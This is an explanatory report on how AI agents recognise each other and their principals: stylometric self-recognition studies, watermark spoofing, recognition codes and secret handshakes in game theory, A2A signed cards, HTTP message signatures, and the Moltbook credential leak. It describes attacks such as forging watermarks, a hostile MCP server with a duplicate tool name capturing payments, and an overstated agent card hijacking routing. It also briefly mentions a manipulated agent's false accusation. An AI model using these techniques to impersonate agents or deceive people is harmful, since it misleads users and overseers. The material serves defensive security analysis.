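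*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ten models from that year could recognize their own writing. Each model read 1,000 texts of about 100 words and 1,000 of about 500 words, a tenth of them its own, and answered whether it had written each one. The models averaged 82% accuracy on the short texts and 72% on the long ones, below the 90% they would have scored by always answering "no". When they had to pick the author from a list of all ten, they were right about one time in ten, no better than guessing. At least 94% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although these had written only 40% of the texts. The models' reasoning often linked good writing with the best-known companies, so they might have credited those companies' models with any well-written text.

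*Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) found that models identified text from their own family well, a better result than Bai and colleagues found for individual models. They did poorly with text from other families, apart from moderate success with GPT, whose output is common in training data.

The strongest current models do better than these results. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to name the source of stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models, without giving them a list of candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so for nearly all of them. But Fable named the right company for only 35% of the texts from the other eight companies, and it named the exact model for just one of 1,792 texts by models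 released in 2026. GPT-6.1 Sol answered OpenAI or Anthropic most of the time.

Style also survives when developers remove names from messages. In *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (Dietrich, 2026), four model families wrote political analyses under the same instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the right family 70% of the time without any examples, and almost always after seeing 40 labelled ones. Llama 3.3 scored about 24% without examples, no better than guessing among four. Claude identified 79% of its own texts, which Dietrich sees as a sign of self-recognition. But it identified 97% of Gemini's, so general skill at telling styles apart explains the result at least as well.

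Simple software can do much of this recognition. Dietrich trained a small classifier on such texts, and it was right about 98% of the time on new topics. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), a classifier given a single output identified the model family 80.4% of the time and the individual model 49.6% of the time.

### Look-alikes

A model that accurately recognises its own writing among honest texts might still be fooled by an imitator. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B whether it had written various one-sentence news summaries. It gave a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries and near zero for those written by people. But it gave similarly high probabilities for summaries by its own base model, the version before its training as an assistant. It apparently recognised text that it could have written,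 which would include a good imitation.

Recognition could also fail between copies of the same model. When G. instructed Llama to write summaries as a pirate, Llama in its ordinary role gave a probability of only 0.05 that it had written them. In the pirate role, it recognised summaries it had written as a dragon as its own with a probability of 0.97, but in the dragon role, it recognised the pirate's summaries with a probability of only 0.30. Two agents that run on one model under different instructions may therefore fail to recognise each other, or only one may recognise the other.

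Some evidence for self-recognition comes from models' internal activity. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) finds that a simple classifier reading this activity can separate a model's own news summaries from human ones, even when they are very short. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that models can tell when someone else has written the start of their reply, which might help an agent notice text falsely presented as its own. But *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes an experiment by Ackerman and colleagues in which adjusting one pattern of internal activity made a model accept or deny authorship of arbitrary texts. Whoever runs the model can make that adjustment, but an outsider can't make it just by sending messages.

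Models already imitate other models' writing style at scale, perhaps without anyone intending to deceive a detector. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Fable, Opus and Gemini attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. Fable had correctly named Moonshot for 93% of the texts by the earlier Kimi K2.5. A model can pick up another model's style by training on its outputs, and Anthropic has accused both companies of training on Claude's outputs. An agent that trusted peers because they wrote like Claude would have trusted Kimi K3 too.

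The same study is relevant to whether an agent could recognize its owner by writing style. Fable named the Reddit account behind 69% of comments by very active users. But Opus named the author of fewer than 2% of texts by people it reported no knowledge of, and most owners would probably be unknown to the model.

None of these studies had an agent deliberately copy a peer's style to win another agent's trust. The closest case that researchers have measured directly is the forgery of text watermarks.

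### Forged watermarks

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a provider builds into a model's output so that a detector can recognise it. In a well-known 2023 method by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, a secret rule sorts the possible next words into a green list and a red list, and the model favours the green ones. If each list covers half the choices, a 200-word text by someone who doesn't know the rule would contain about 100 green words, give or take 7. A count of 140 would therefore be strong evidence that the text carries the watermark.

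Readers can't see the watermark's pattern, but every user of the model receives samples of it. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025) traces the work on forging watermarks, known as spoofing. In 2023, Sadasivan and colleagues showed that an outsider could reconstruct the lists and produce watermarked text without the provider's model. Jovanović and colleagues published further work on spoofing in 2024. The secret rule does worse on the observation test than a signing key because someone who watches enough traffic can learn how to make the mark.

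*DITTO* (2025) shows that an attacker can make one model produce text with another model's watermark. The attacker needs no access to the target model's internals, and the forgery works on two main types of watermark with little visible loss of text quality. As with Kimi K3 and Claude's style, a model that learns from another model's output can pick up the features others use to recognise that model.

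A forger can also start from genuine text. In piggyback spoofing, which Pang and colleagues described in 2024, someone changes a few words of a watermarked passage so that its meaning changes while the watermark survives. *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) gives the example of praise turned into harsh criticism that still appears to come from the original model. A digital signature would fail if a single letter changed, but watermark designers want their marks to survive light editing, and the forger exploits that tolerance.

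The main defences tie the watermark to the meaning of the text. A 2024 version made forgery from scratch harder but often missed piggyback spoofing, because changing a few words barely altered its measure of meaning. The 2025 defence trains that measure to shift sharply only when an edit changes the meaning. Limiting access to the detector should also help, since some attacks depend on querying it many times, as noted in *RLSpoofer* (2026), which offers a less resource-intensive way to test how well watermarks resist forgery.

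These studies measure whether forged text fools a detector. None of them tests an agent that uses a watermark to decide whether to trust a peer. Even if nobody could forge the watermark, such an agent could not use it to distinguish a colleague's agent from a stranger's agent running on the same model, because the watermark identifies the model that wrote the text.

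## Pre-agreed codes and their imitators

Unlike a watermark, a pre-agreed recognition code can show that a player belongs to a particular group. A well-documented example comes from two programming competitions held in 2004 and 2005 to mark twenty years since Robert Axelrod published his computer tournaments of the Prisoner's Dilemma. A team from the University of Southampton won the noisy tournament both times. *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007) explains how the team won.

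### Recognition by opening moves

In an iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, the same two players meet for many rounds and can react to each other's earlier moves. Each program in the tournament played a separate game against every other program, and the program with the highest total score won. Each round used the payoffs of the one-shot game described earlier. A standard strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Noise gives each move a small probability, typically one in ten, of coming out as the opposite of what the program chose. A single accidental defection can then start two tit-for-tat players retaliating against each other.

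The organisers allowed multiple entries, so the Southampton researchers entered teams of programs. Each program opened every game with a fixed sequence of cooperations and defections and compared the opponent's opening moves with the codes it knew. If they matched, the program cooperated from then on and ignored accidental defections. If they did not, it defected for the rest of the game, which protected it from exploitation and kept rivals' scores down.

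One program in each team was the leader. An ordinary member that recognised the leader kept cooperating while the leader kept defecting, so the leader earned 5 points a round and the member earned none. Against outsiders, the leader cooperated for two moves and then played tit-for-tat.

Rogers and colleagues ran simulations to find out how long the code should be. Each game lasted 200 rounds, a number the programs were not given. Teams of two to five programs faced 18 other strategies, ranging from constant defection to refined versions of tit-for-tat. The researchers tested codes of 1 to 16 moves, assigned them randomly, and averaged the results across 1,000 tournaments. To measure what the team had added, they divided the leader's score by that of an ordinary tit-for-tat player.

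The best code length was about seven moves without noise and three with it, regardless of the size of the team or the field. If a code is too short, outsiders often match it by accident. A longer code leaves fewer rounds to benefit from recognition, and under noise each extra move adds another chance of an error that keeps one member from recognizing another.

### The arithmetic of an eight-move code

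Each move has two possible values, so there are 2⁸ = 256 sequences of eight moves. A player that moves at random has a 1 in 256 chance of matching a given code.

With 10% noise, a true member's eight-move code arrives intact with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43%, so its colleague would take it for an outsider more than half the time. Rogers and colleagues use a stricter measure, the probability that both players' codes arrive intact. For a code of *L* moves and an error rate *γ*, this is (1 − *γ*)²ᴸ, or about 19% here.

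Suppose members also accept a sequence with one wrong move. The probability of exactly one error in eight moves is 8 × 0.1 × 0.9⁷, about 38%, so the chance of recognising a true member rises to 81%. But members now accept nine sequences, the code itself and the eight that differ from it in one move, so accidental matches rise to 9 in 256, or about 3.5%.

Error-correcting codes, which engineers developed for unreliable communication lines, improve on this trade-off. They use only sequences that differ from one another in several places, so that a receiver can work out which one the sender meant even after a few errors. Rogers and colleagues compared three of them with the best uncorrected code:

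| Code | Moves used | Random outsider matches neither team code | Two members recognise each other | Leader's score relative to tit-for-tat, team of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3 | 75% | 53% | 1.14 |
| Hamming, one block | 7 | 88% | 72% | 1.18 |
| Hamming, two blocks | 14 | 99% | 53% | 1.16 |
| BCH, corrects up to three errors | 15 | 94% | 89% | 1.22 |

The percentages assume that outsiders move at random, which real strategies rarely do. For example, a program that always cooperates would always match a code consisting only of cooperation. The team therefore chose its competition codes by testing every candidate against the 18 strategies.

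An accidental match may have affected the 2005 competition league that allowed each entrant only one program. In *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Slany and Kienreich report that two low-scoring programs switched to steady cooperation against two of the strongest programs, one of which was their own, even when the strong programs defected. They first suspected a hidden team but later decided that this was most likely wrong. Both strong programs made moves meant to repair accidental defections, and these moves had apparently triggered the cooperation.

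In 2004, the Southampton team used the one-block Hamming code, and its leader won, scoring 13% more than the best outsider. The team's size also helped, as it had entered 112 of the 223 programs that Slany and Kienreich count in the field. They calculate that their own rival team would have won by 43% with a hundred more members. In 2005, the organisers limited each institution to 20 programs, and the Southampton leader, now using the BCH code, won the noisy tournament by 5%.

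The simulations give better evidence that small teams can succeed. With 10% noise, a team of three among 18 competitors produced the winner 86% of the time, compared with 36% without noise. Noise interfered with recognition, but it did more harm to rivals that depended on reciprocity.

### Why the leader had its own code

A rival that copied the ordinary members' code could get them to cooperate and then defect against them. To guard against this, if a player they had recognised as a colleague then defected more often than noise could explain, members stopped treating it as one and defected for the rest of the game, so an impostor could exploit a member for only a few rounds.

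This check could not protect the leader's code, because the real leader was supposed to defect constantly. A rival that learned the code could have taken 5 points a round from every ordinary member it met. Because the leader had a separate code, a rival could not learn it by playing ordinary members. Each rival played the leader only once, and Rogers and colleagues judged that a rival had little chance of learning the code from one game.

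The protection came from the tournament's rules. A fixed code fails the observation test because members show it to everyone they play before they know whether the opponent belongs to their group. If the same players had met over repeated tournaments, the leader's code would have been as exposed as the members'.

### Robson's secret handshake

Biologists and economists have studied what happens when imitators have unlimited time to appear. In their models, successful strategies spread through a population, and new strategies, called mutants, occasionally arise. *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (Robson, 1990) introduced a mutant with a signal that does not reduce its fitness. This signal became known as the secret handshake. The mutant cooperates with anyone who gives the signal and treats everyone else as the existing population does.

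In a population that always defects in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, everyone earns 1 point a game. A mutant that cooperates only with other mutants also earns 1 against a defector, but two mutants who meet earn 3 each. Mutants never do worse than defectors and sometimes do better, so they spread.

Then a new mutant gives the signal and defects. Let *h* be the share of honest signallers in the population, *f* the share of these imitators and *d* the share of plain defectors. If players meet at random, their average scores are:

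- Honest signaller: 3*h* + *d*
- Imitator: 5*h* + *f* + *d*
- Plain defector: 1

The imitators always outscore the honest signallers, by 2*h* + *f*. The honest signallers outscore the plain defectors only while *f* is less than 2*h*, which means more than a third of signallers must be honest, as in the earlier example with forgers. The imitators gain on the honest signallers at every stage, so nothing in the model keeps the honest share above a third. Robson concludes that players can reach the better outcome "temporarily but not permanently".

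Whether imitators can undermine a pre-agreed signal, or handshake, depends on the game. In a Stag Hunt, a player does better by cooperating with a cooperator than by exploiting one. If mutual cooperation gives each player 5 points and defecting against a cooperator gives 3, an imitator who sends the signal and then defects gets 2 points fewer than by cooperating. Robson's simplest example is a coordination game, where the handshake can move a population permanently to the better outcome. Robson also argues that the handshake makes cooperation seem ultimately inevitable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

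The handshake also has to be new to the population. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) summarises later objections by Wärneryd and Schlag that the argument fails if the existing players already use every available signal, or if they respond to the new signal in a way that leaves the mutants worse off.

*Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma* (Wiseman and Yilankaya, 1999) examines what happens after the imitators win. A new group can arise with a different handshake, spread among the defectors and attract imitators of its own. As mutations become extremely rare, the population spends on average half its time cooperating. Simulations with more frequent mutations sometimes produced long periods of cooperation, which were generally more likely when the gain from mutual cooperation was large and the gain from cheating was small.

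In this version, sending the handshake slightly lowers an agent's payoff, which gives the population another way back to its starting point. *Observations on Cooperation* (2020) explains that once no honest signallers remain, the signal brings no benefit, so defectors who don't send it do slightly better than those who do.

### Tags and compulsory kindness

A tag is an observable trait, such as a marking or an accent, that can serve as a recognition signal without prior agreement. In *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity* (2001), Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod simulated populations of 100 agents, each with a tag between 0 and 1 and a tolerance. An agent helped another if the difference between their tags was no greater than its own tolerance. Each time, the donor lost 0.1 points and the recipient gained 1. The agents had no memory of earlier encounters. Those with higher scores left more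 offspring, which inherited their tag and tolerance apart from occasional mutations.

When each agent had three chances to help per generation, they helped in 73.6% of encounters on average. Clusters of agents with nearly identical tags grew because their members helped one another. Over time their tolerance drifted upwards, until a mutant appeared with a tag close enough to receive their help and a tolerance too low to return it. Helping fell sharply as the mutant's offspring replaced the old cluster, then recovered because the offspring shared a tag and helped one another.

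That recovery depended on how the model defined tolerance. Tolerance could not fall below zero, and a difference of zero counted as within tolerance, so two agents with identical tags always helped each other. The model therefore left out the imitator that defeats Robson's handshake, an agent that displays a tag but refuses to help others with the same one.

Edmonds and Hales (2003), in *Replication, Replication and Replication*, rebuilt the simulation and tested this rule. When they required the difference between tags to be strictly smaller than the tolerance, an agent could refuse to help its own copies, and helping fell to 0.0% in every setting they tried. In another test, they kept the original rule but added a small random error whenever an agent passed its tag to its offspring. With three chances to help, the rate fell from about 74% to between 1.5% and 5%, depending on how the program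 handled reproduction. The error should have made little difference if rough similarity had been enough.

Edmonds and Hales conclude that the original result shows the effect of "compulsory donation" among agents with identical tags. We can therefore learn little from the model about signals that a cheat can display, but it does show how well recognition works when the signal guarantees the behaviour. A few such signals exist in nature. Traulsen and Nowak (2007), in *Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations*, cite a social amoeba in which cell adhesion is both the tag and the help, so a cell cannot display the tag without helping.

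### What keeps a convention honest

Making a signal expensive may not keep imitators out. Hugh-Jones and Reinstein (2009) observe in *Secret Santa* that free-riders will pay a cost that is too small and then behave selfishly, and that an effective signal may be prohibitively expensive. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, an honest player who is recognised by another honest signaller scores 3 instead of 1, while an imitator who is mistaken for honest scores 5 instead of 1. Sending the signal must therefore take away more than 4 points to deter the imitator, but the honest player gains only 2 from being recognised.

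Signals stay honest when cheats face higher costs than honest players or gain less. In *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour (2026) note that theorists now tie honesty to the cost of cheating rather than to waste as such. In their own simulations, each of 100 signals had a fixed cost that was the same for every sender. Cooperation survived in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but most encounters paired a cooperator with a defector, and players kept moving to new signals as defectors exploited the old ones. In the Stag Hunt, the same process led to almost complete cooperation.

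Punishment can make a signal less worthwhile for an imitator than for an honest player. Suppose two players exchange signals and then play *n* rounds, and an honest player defects permanently after its partner defects. Without noise, two honest players each gain 2*n* points over mutual defection, while an imitator that defects at once gains only 4. If sending the signal loses a player more than 4 points but less than 2*n*, it would deter this imitator and still be worth sending for an honest player. If sending it loses no points, punishment limits the damage but doesn't make imitation unprofitable. An imitator that knows when the game will end can also cooperate until the last round and then defect, which is one reason to keep the length unknown.

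Punishment can work between players who meet only once if they can see how a partner has treated others. *Observations on Cooperation* describes a population whose members cooperate based on their partners' observed past actions. In that population, the handshake gives mutants no advantage, because the small loss from using it outweighs the little they gain from cooperating when others would not.

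Secrecy protects a code only until an outsider learns it, and members have to show it to use it. A code stays secret longer where outsiders have little reason to look for it. *Evolution of Cooperation Via Covert Signaling* (2015) examines ambiguous signals that help people find like-minded partners, but in situations where partners share interests and neither gains by defecting.

Groups can also keep changing the signal. In Traulsen and Nowak's model, there are *K* possible tags, and defectors can display any of them. A cooperator pays a cost *c* to give a benefit *b* to anyone with the same tag. Defectors eventually discover each tag in use, and cooperation restarts when cooperators appear with another. Averaged over time, and provided that mutations are rare and selection is weak, cooperators outnumber defectors if

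*b*/*c* > (*K* + 1)/(*K* − 1).

With two tags, the benefit must be more than three times the cost. With eleven, 1.2 times is enough, because cooperators have more unused tags to move to.

This formula assumes that a player is equally likely to switch to any other combination of tag and behaviour, so a defector with a red tag can become a cooperator with a blue one in a single step. If players change their behaviour alone at a rate *u*, and change both behaviour and tag together at a rate *v*, the condition becomes *b*/*c* > 1 + 2*u*/*v*. If *u* is ten times *v*, the benefit must be more than 21 times the cost. Cooperators therefore need many possible codes and must also move to new ones fast enough to stay ahead of the defectors who copy them.

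## Signed messages and signed agent cards

A digital signature, unlike a fixed recognition code, can appear in public any number of times without revealing the secret behind it, so it suits agents that deal with strangers. The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, which Google launched in April 2025 and later donated to the Linux Foundation, uses signatures. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that companies in several industries now run A2A in production. Version 1.0 came out in March 2026, and Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) lists signed agent cards among the project's main security improvements.

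### From the card to the first request

An agent card is a file in which an agent states its name, skills, address and accepted forms of login. Suppose the clinic's purchasing agent wants a quote from a supplier's sales agent that it has never dealt with. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the exchange goes like this:

1. The purchasing agent finds the sales agent's card. It can look at a fixed path on the supplier's web domain, search a registry, or use an address that the clinic's staff entered in advance.
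2. If the card has a signature, the purchasing agent checks it.
3. The purchasing agent reads which login schemes the sales agent accepts. It then obtains a credential outside the protocol, for instance from a login service that the supplier trusts.
4. It sends its request with the credential attached, and does the same with every later request.
5. The sales agent checks the credential each time and applies its own rules about what this client may do.

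The sales agent therefore identifies itself with its card and web certificate, while the purchasing agent uses a login credential.

*Card Signing*, part of the documentation for the agent-building framework AG2, explains why the card needs protection. A client reads the card before it has any reason to trust the other side. Someone who altered the card could send the client's requests to a different machine, remove a login requirement or list skills the agent doesn't have.

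### Signing and checking the card

Cards use JSON, a text format in which two programs can write the same content with different spacing or field order. A signature fails if a single character changes, so the provider first converts the card to a standard form. It sorts the fields, removes unnecessary spaces, drops certain default values and leaves out the signature field. The provider then signs the result with its private key and attaches a short header that names the algorithm and the key. The client converts the received card to the same standard form, obtains the public key and verifies the signature.

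The client also needs to know that it has the right public key. The header can include a web address where the client can download the key, but whoever wrote the card chose that address. If the client accepts any key it finds there, a successful check shows only that the card's author controls the key, so an impostor's card could pass too. The signature ties the card to the supplier only if the client already has the supplier's key or confirms that the address belongs to the supplier. The specification allows clients to keep a store of trusted keys but doesn't require it.

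A client that downloads the card directly from the supplier's domain already gets some protection from HTTPS, because the domain's certificate identifies the server. A card signature is more useful when the card comes from a registry or a stored copy. It also helps if an intruder can change the card on the supplier's server but doesn't have the signing key, provided the client got the public key from a different source.

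### What version 1.0 requires

The specification uses the standard vocabulary of internet protocols, in which "must" means required, "should" means required unless there is a good reason for an exception, and "may" means optional.

| Step | Status in version 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Server makes a card available | Must |
| Both sides encrypt the connection in production | Must |
| Client checks the server's web certificate | Should |
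| Server authenticates every request, using the login scheme it declares | Must |
| Provider signs the card | May |
| Client verifies at least one signature before trusting a card | Should |
| Client refuses expired or revoked keys when it verifies a signature | Must |
| Server decides what an authenticated client may do | Left to each developer |

A provider can comply fully without ever signing a card. In AG2, signing and checking are separate settings, and a developer has to turn on both. A signature protects only the clients that check it. A client that also accepts unsigned cards gains little from checking, because someone who alters a card can remove the signature.

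The card's signature doesn't cover the messages that follow. In the specification's sample requests, the client identifies itself with a bearer token, a string of characters that, like a password, works for anyone who has it. The server and any program that handles the decrypted request could therefore reuse it. For long jobs, the client can give the server a web address and a second token. The server includes this token when it reports back, so the report also depends on a shared secret.

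A2A has only two roles for the sender of a message, "user" and "agent". An agent that makes a request has the role "user", even if no person is involved. If a developer passes that role directly to the receiving model, the other agent's request will appear in the model's input as a user's, which adds to the role confusion that Ye and colleagues found.

### Signing a web request

A signature on each request would tie the sender to the content, which a bearer token can't do. *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024), also known as RFC 9421, defines a standard way to do this for web traffic. Web requests often pass through intermediaries that change parts of them, so a signature over the whole request would often fail. The standard therefore lets the sender choose which parts to sign. OpenLink Software's guide to the standard, also titled *HTTP Message Signatures*, advises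 the two sides to agree in advance on those parts, the algorithms and how they will identify keys.

For the clinic's glove order, the purchasing agent could sign:

- the method, which tells the server whether the request fetches or submits something
- the full web address of the payment agent
- a digest of the order, which is a short value that changes if anyone alters the text
- the time of signing and an expiry time
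- a nonce and the name of the signing key

The payment agent recalculates the digest from the order it received, then checks the signature and the times. If the two sides had not agreed to sign the digest, someone handling the request could change the amount or the bank account and the signature would still be valid. Signing the address also stops anyone from sending the same request to a different server.

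The expiry time limits replay. If the purchasing agent signs a request at 10:00 with an expiry of 10:01, a copy sent at 10:05 fails. A copy sent thirty seconds after the original would pass if the payment agent checked only the time, so it also needs to store the nonces it has seen and reject any repeats. It can delete each nonce once the request has expired, so at 100 requests a second and a limit of one minute, it would have to store about 6,000. This method also avoids the extra exchange in which the payment agent sends a challenge, but the two machines' clocks have to agree closely. RFC 9421 makes the times and the nonce optional, so a receiver that needs protection against replay has to require them.

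Web Bot Auth is an Internet Engineering Task Force project to apply this standard to crawlers and agents that visit websites. Websites have long identified these visitors by lists of network addresses or by a name that the visitor's software writes in its request, which anyone can copy. Under the 2025 drafts, an operator publishes its public keys on its domain, and its agent signs each request. The signature must cover at least the website's name or the page's full address, plus a creation time, an expiry time and a key identifier.

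That minimum shows which operator's agent is visiting, and a signature made for one website fails at another. But if an agent signs only the website's name, someone who obtains the signature could attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires. A website that accepts orders or payments from agents would need them to sign the content of each request as well. The signature identifies only the operator, so identifying the customer the agent is working for takes a different kind of credential.

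### Four protocols compared

*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, February 2026) compares A2A with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Agora and the Agent Network Protocol (ANP). MCP, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects agents to tools and data. Agora lets agents negotiate how they will communicate, using shared documents that describe each format. ANP gives each agent a decentralised identifier, and the agent can use a private key to prove the identifier is its own without any central authority.

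The researchers listed twelve weaknesses and rated each protocol's exposure to them. They scored likelihood and impact from 1 to 3 and multiplied the two scores. They counted a product of 1 or 2 as low risk, 3 or 4 as medium, and 6 or 9 as high.

| Protocol | How a party shows who it is | Overall risk while agents are running |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | Clients find tool servers by name and description; later versions added login tokens | High |
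| A2A | Login tokens, and a name that the agent chooses for its own card | Moderate |
| Agora | Agents declare their own identity, and proof is optional | High |
| ANP | Decentralised identifier backed by a key | Mixed |

ANP did best when agents first join a network, because it was the only one of the four protocols that guaranteed identity cryptographically. None of the four had a low risk for every weakness at that stage. All four had a medium to high risk during updates, when old credentials can remain valid and someone can reinstall a version with known flaws.

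These ratings are the researchers' judgements from design documents, since there were few public deployments to study. One needs an update because Anbiaee and colleagues describe A2A cards as unsigned, whereas version 1.0 lets providers sign them. Their concern still applies to any provider that doesn't.

They also tested one weakness in MCP. MCP had no standard way to tie a tool to its provider cryptographically, so two servers could offer tools with the same name. The researchers set up an approved payment server and a hostile one whose tools had the same name, then had a client request the same payment 100 times under each condition.

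| How the client chose | Payments sent to the hostile server, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| First match, approved server listed first | 0 |
| First match, hostile server listed first | 100 |
| Best description, approved server's more reassuring | 0 |
| Best description, hostile server's more reassuring | 100 |
| Identical descriptions, random choice | 52 |

The client followed a fixed rule in each case, so the results were largely predictable from the design. They confirm that nothing in the protocol prevented this mistake, but they don't show how often real systems make it. Anbiaee and colleagues propose making the provider part of the tool's identity and verifying it with a certificate or signature. A client could then insist on the approved provider regardless of the descriptions.

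### Signed cards with false claims

Verifying a signed card establishes who wrote it and that nobody has changed it since, but the provider could still have exaggerated the agent's abilities. Tom Neaves of the security company Trustwave demonstrated this problem in 2025 with a small A2A system in which a language model read the available cards and chose an agent for each job. Neaves gave one agent a card that greatly overstated its abilities, and the model sent it all the users' requests, including those that another agent should have handled.

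This was a single demonstration, so it doesn't give a success rate for other models or systems. But a signature would have made no difference, because the agent's own provider could have signed the exaggerated card. Similarly, when the client in the MCP experiment chose by description, the more reassuring description won every payment. ANP doesn't solve this problem either. Anbiaee and colleagues point out that its agents declare their own capabilities, so a dishonest agent with a secure identifier can still claim valuable skills to attract work.

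Someone other than the provider has to check the card's claims. A testing organisation could sign a statement that the agent passed a particular test, but this has the same limits as a signed similarity score. A provider can replace the model behind an address, or change its instructions, without changing the card, so the card's signature stays valid. Anbiaee and colleagues describe "rug pulls", in which an agent or tool behaves well until others depend on it and then turns hostile.

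An honest provider's agent can also send harmful messages if someone manipulates it. A signature on Ash's false accusation would have been valid, and might have made the accusation more convincing.

### The Moltbook exposure

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents on which Ash tried to post, shows what can happen when an attacker can get agents' credentials. In early 2026, the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read and change the site's entire database. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the site's public code included a database key. This is normal for the database service Moltbook used, provided the owner also sets rules for which records each visitor can see, but Moltbook had not set those rules.

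Moltbook's database held login tokens for 1.5 million agents, 35,000 email addresses and private messages from 4,060 conversations. Anyone with an agent's token could post and send messages as that agent, and the site's best-known agents were among those exposed. In some of the private messages, agents had shared passwords for outside services. Wiz contacted the site's maintainer at 21:48 UTC on 31 January, and the maintainer made the final fix at 01:00 the next morning. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, independently found the same fault. Wiz reported no cases of anyone using the tokens to impersonate an agent.

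Moltbook used login tokens rather than signing keys. A site often keeps a copy of each login token so that it can recognise it, and a single leak can then expose every user. With signatures, Moltbook would have needed to store only public keys, which are useless to an impostor. Each agent would have kept its own private key, and an attacker would have had to steal the keys one at a time. That advantage disappears if a platform creates and stores the private keys for its users.

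Wiz could also edit other agents' posts without using their tokens, and this remained possible for about an hour after the first fix. If the agents had signed their posts, readers could have detected the changes, as long as they got the public keys from somewhere other than the database that held the posts. Otherwise an intruder could have replaced the keys along with the posts.

The database also showed that only about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of about 88 each. Moltbook had no way to tell whether an account belonged to an AI agent or a person running a script. Signatures would not have changed that, because one person can create any number of keys and sign correctly with each.

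### When the algorithm is weak

All of these methods also depend on the mathematics behind the signature. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than intended.

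Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had told operators of the most sensitive government systems to speed up the same change. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collected early reactions, including one from Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed. Prince advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main families of public-key algorithms in use. The Financial Times later reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a common form of RSA. Of the A2A specification's two example algorithms for signing cards, one uses elliptic curves and the other uses RSA.

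The statement doesn't explain what an attacker could do with the weaknesses. In the worst case for signatures, an attacker could work out an agent's private key from its public key, which the agent has to publish. Revoking the key and creating another, the usual response to a stolen key, wouldn't help because a new key for the same algorithm would be just as exposed. The agent and everyone who checks its signatures would need to switch to a new algorithm.

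The timing of the change affects signatures and encryption differently. An attacker can record encrypted messages now and read them if the algorithm fails later. If the payment agent checked a fresh signature while the algorithm was still secure, that check remains valid after a later failure. But stored orders and cards would lose much of their value as evidence, as they do after a key theft, unless their owners had trustworthy timestamps from before the failure.

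Newer algorithms can fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK was only a candidate for standardisation and no production system used it, so the attack does not count against the standards NIST has already approved. But it gives developers a reason to make algorithms easy to replace. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) also argues for this flexibility, calling it a better measure of readiness than confidence in any single algorithm.

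A2A has some of this flexibility. Each card signature names its algorithm, and the specification allows several signatures per card so that providers can change keys gradually. A provider could therefore sign a card with both an old and a new algorithm while clients update their software. However, the specification recommends only that clients verify at least one signature. A client that still accepts the old algorithm on its own would accept a card forged with it, so the new signature doesn't protect that client until it stops accepting cards signed only with the old algorithm.

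## Credentials that show for whom an agent acts

A signature shows that someone used a particular key, but the receiver still has to know whom or what the key identifies. Suppose the clinic rents its purchasing agent from a software company that runs the same product for 300 clinics. A commercial language model generates the agent's text. One running copy of the program, called an instance, handles this clinic's orders with its own memory and instructions. The clinic's manager has told it what it may buy. The agent's identity could refer to the model, the instance, the company that operates it, or the manager it acts for, called its principal.

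Now the payment agent receives an order for gloves with a valid signature from the software company's key. The order did come from the company's servers. But the agents of all 300 clinics send their orders from those servers, so another clinic's agent could have sent this one. Keys that belong to the model's provider, the instance or the manager leave other gaps:

| Whose key made the signature | What a valid signature shows | What it leaves open |
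|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The provider vouches that its model wrote the text | Which of the model's many users is asking |
| Instance | The sender holds the same key as in earlier messages | Who runs it, and for whom |
| Operator | The message came from this company's service | Which customer it is for |
| Principal | Someone with the manager's key approved the message | Whether that was the manager or an agent |

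Engineers who write internet standards are still working out what it means to identify an agent. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a November 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) at which two working groups discussed the difference between identifying a piece of software and one instance of it. The difference matters more when an agent starts a subagent for part of a job, because a service then has to decide which of the two it needs to know about. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the US standards agency NIST has asked companies whether an agent's identity should last for one task or stay fixed, and whether it should be tied to hardware, software or an organisation.

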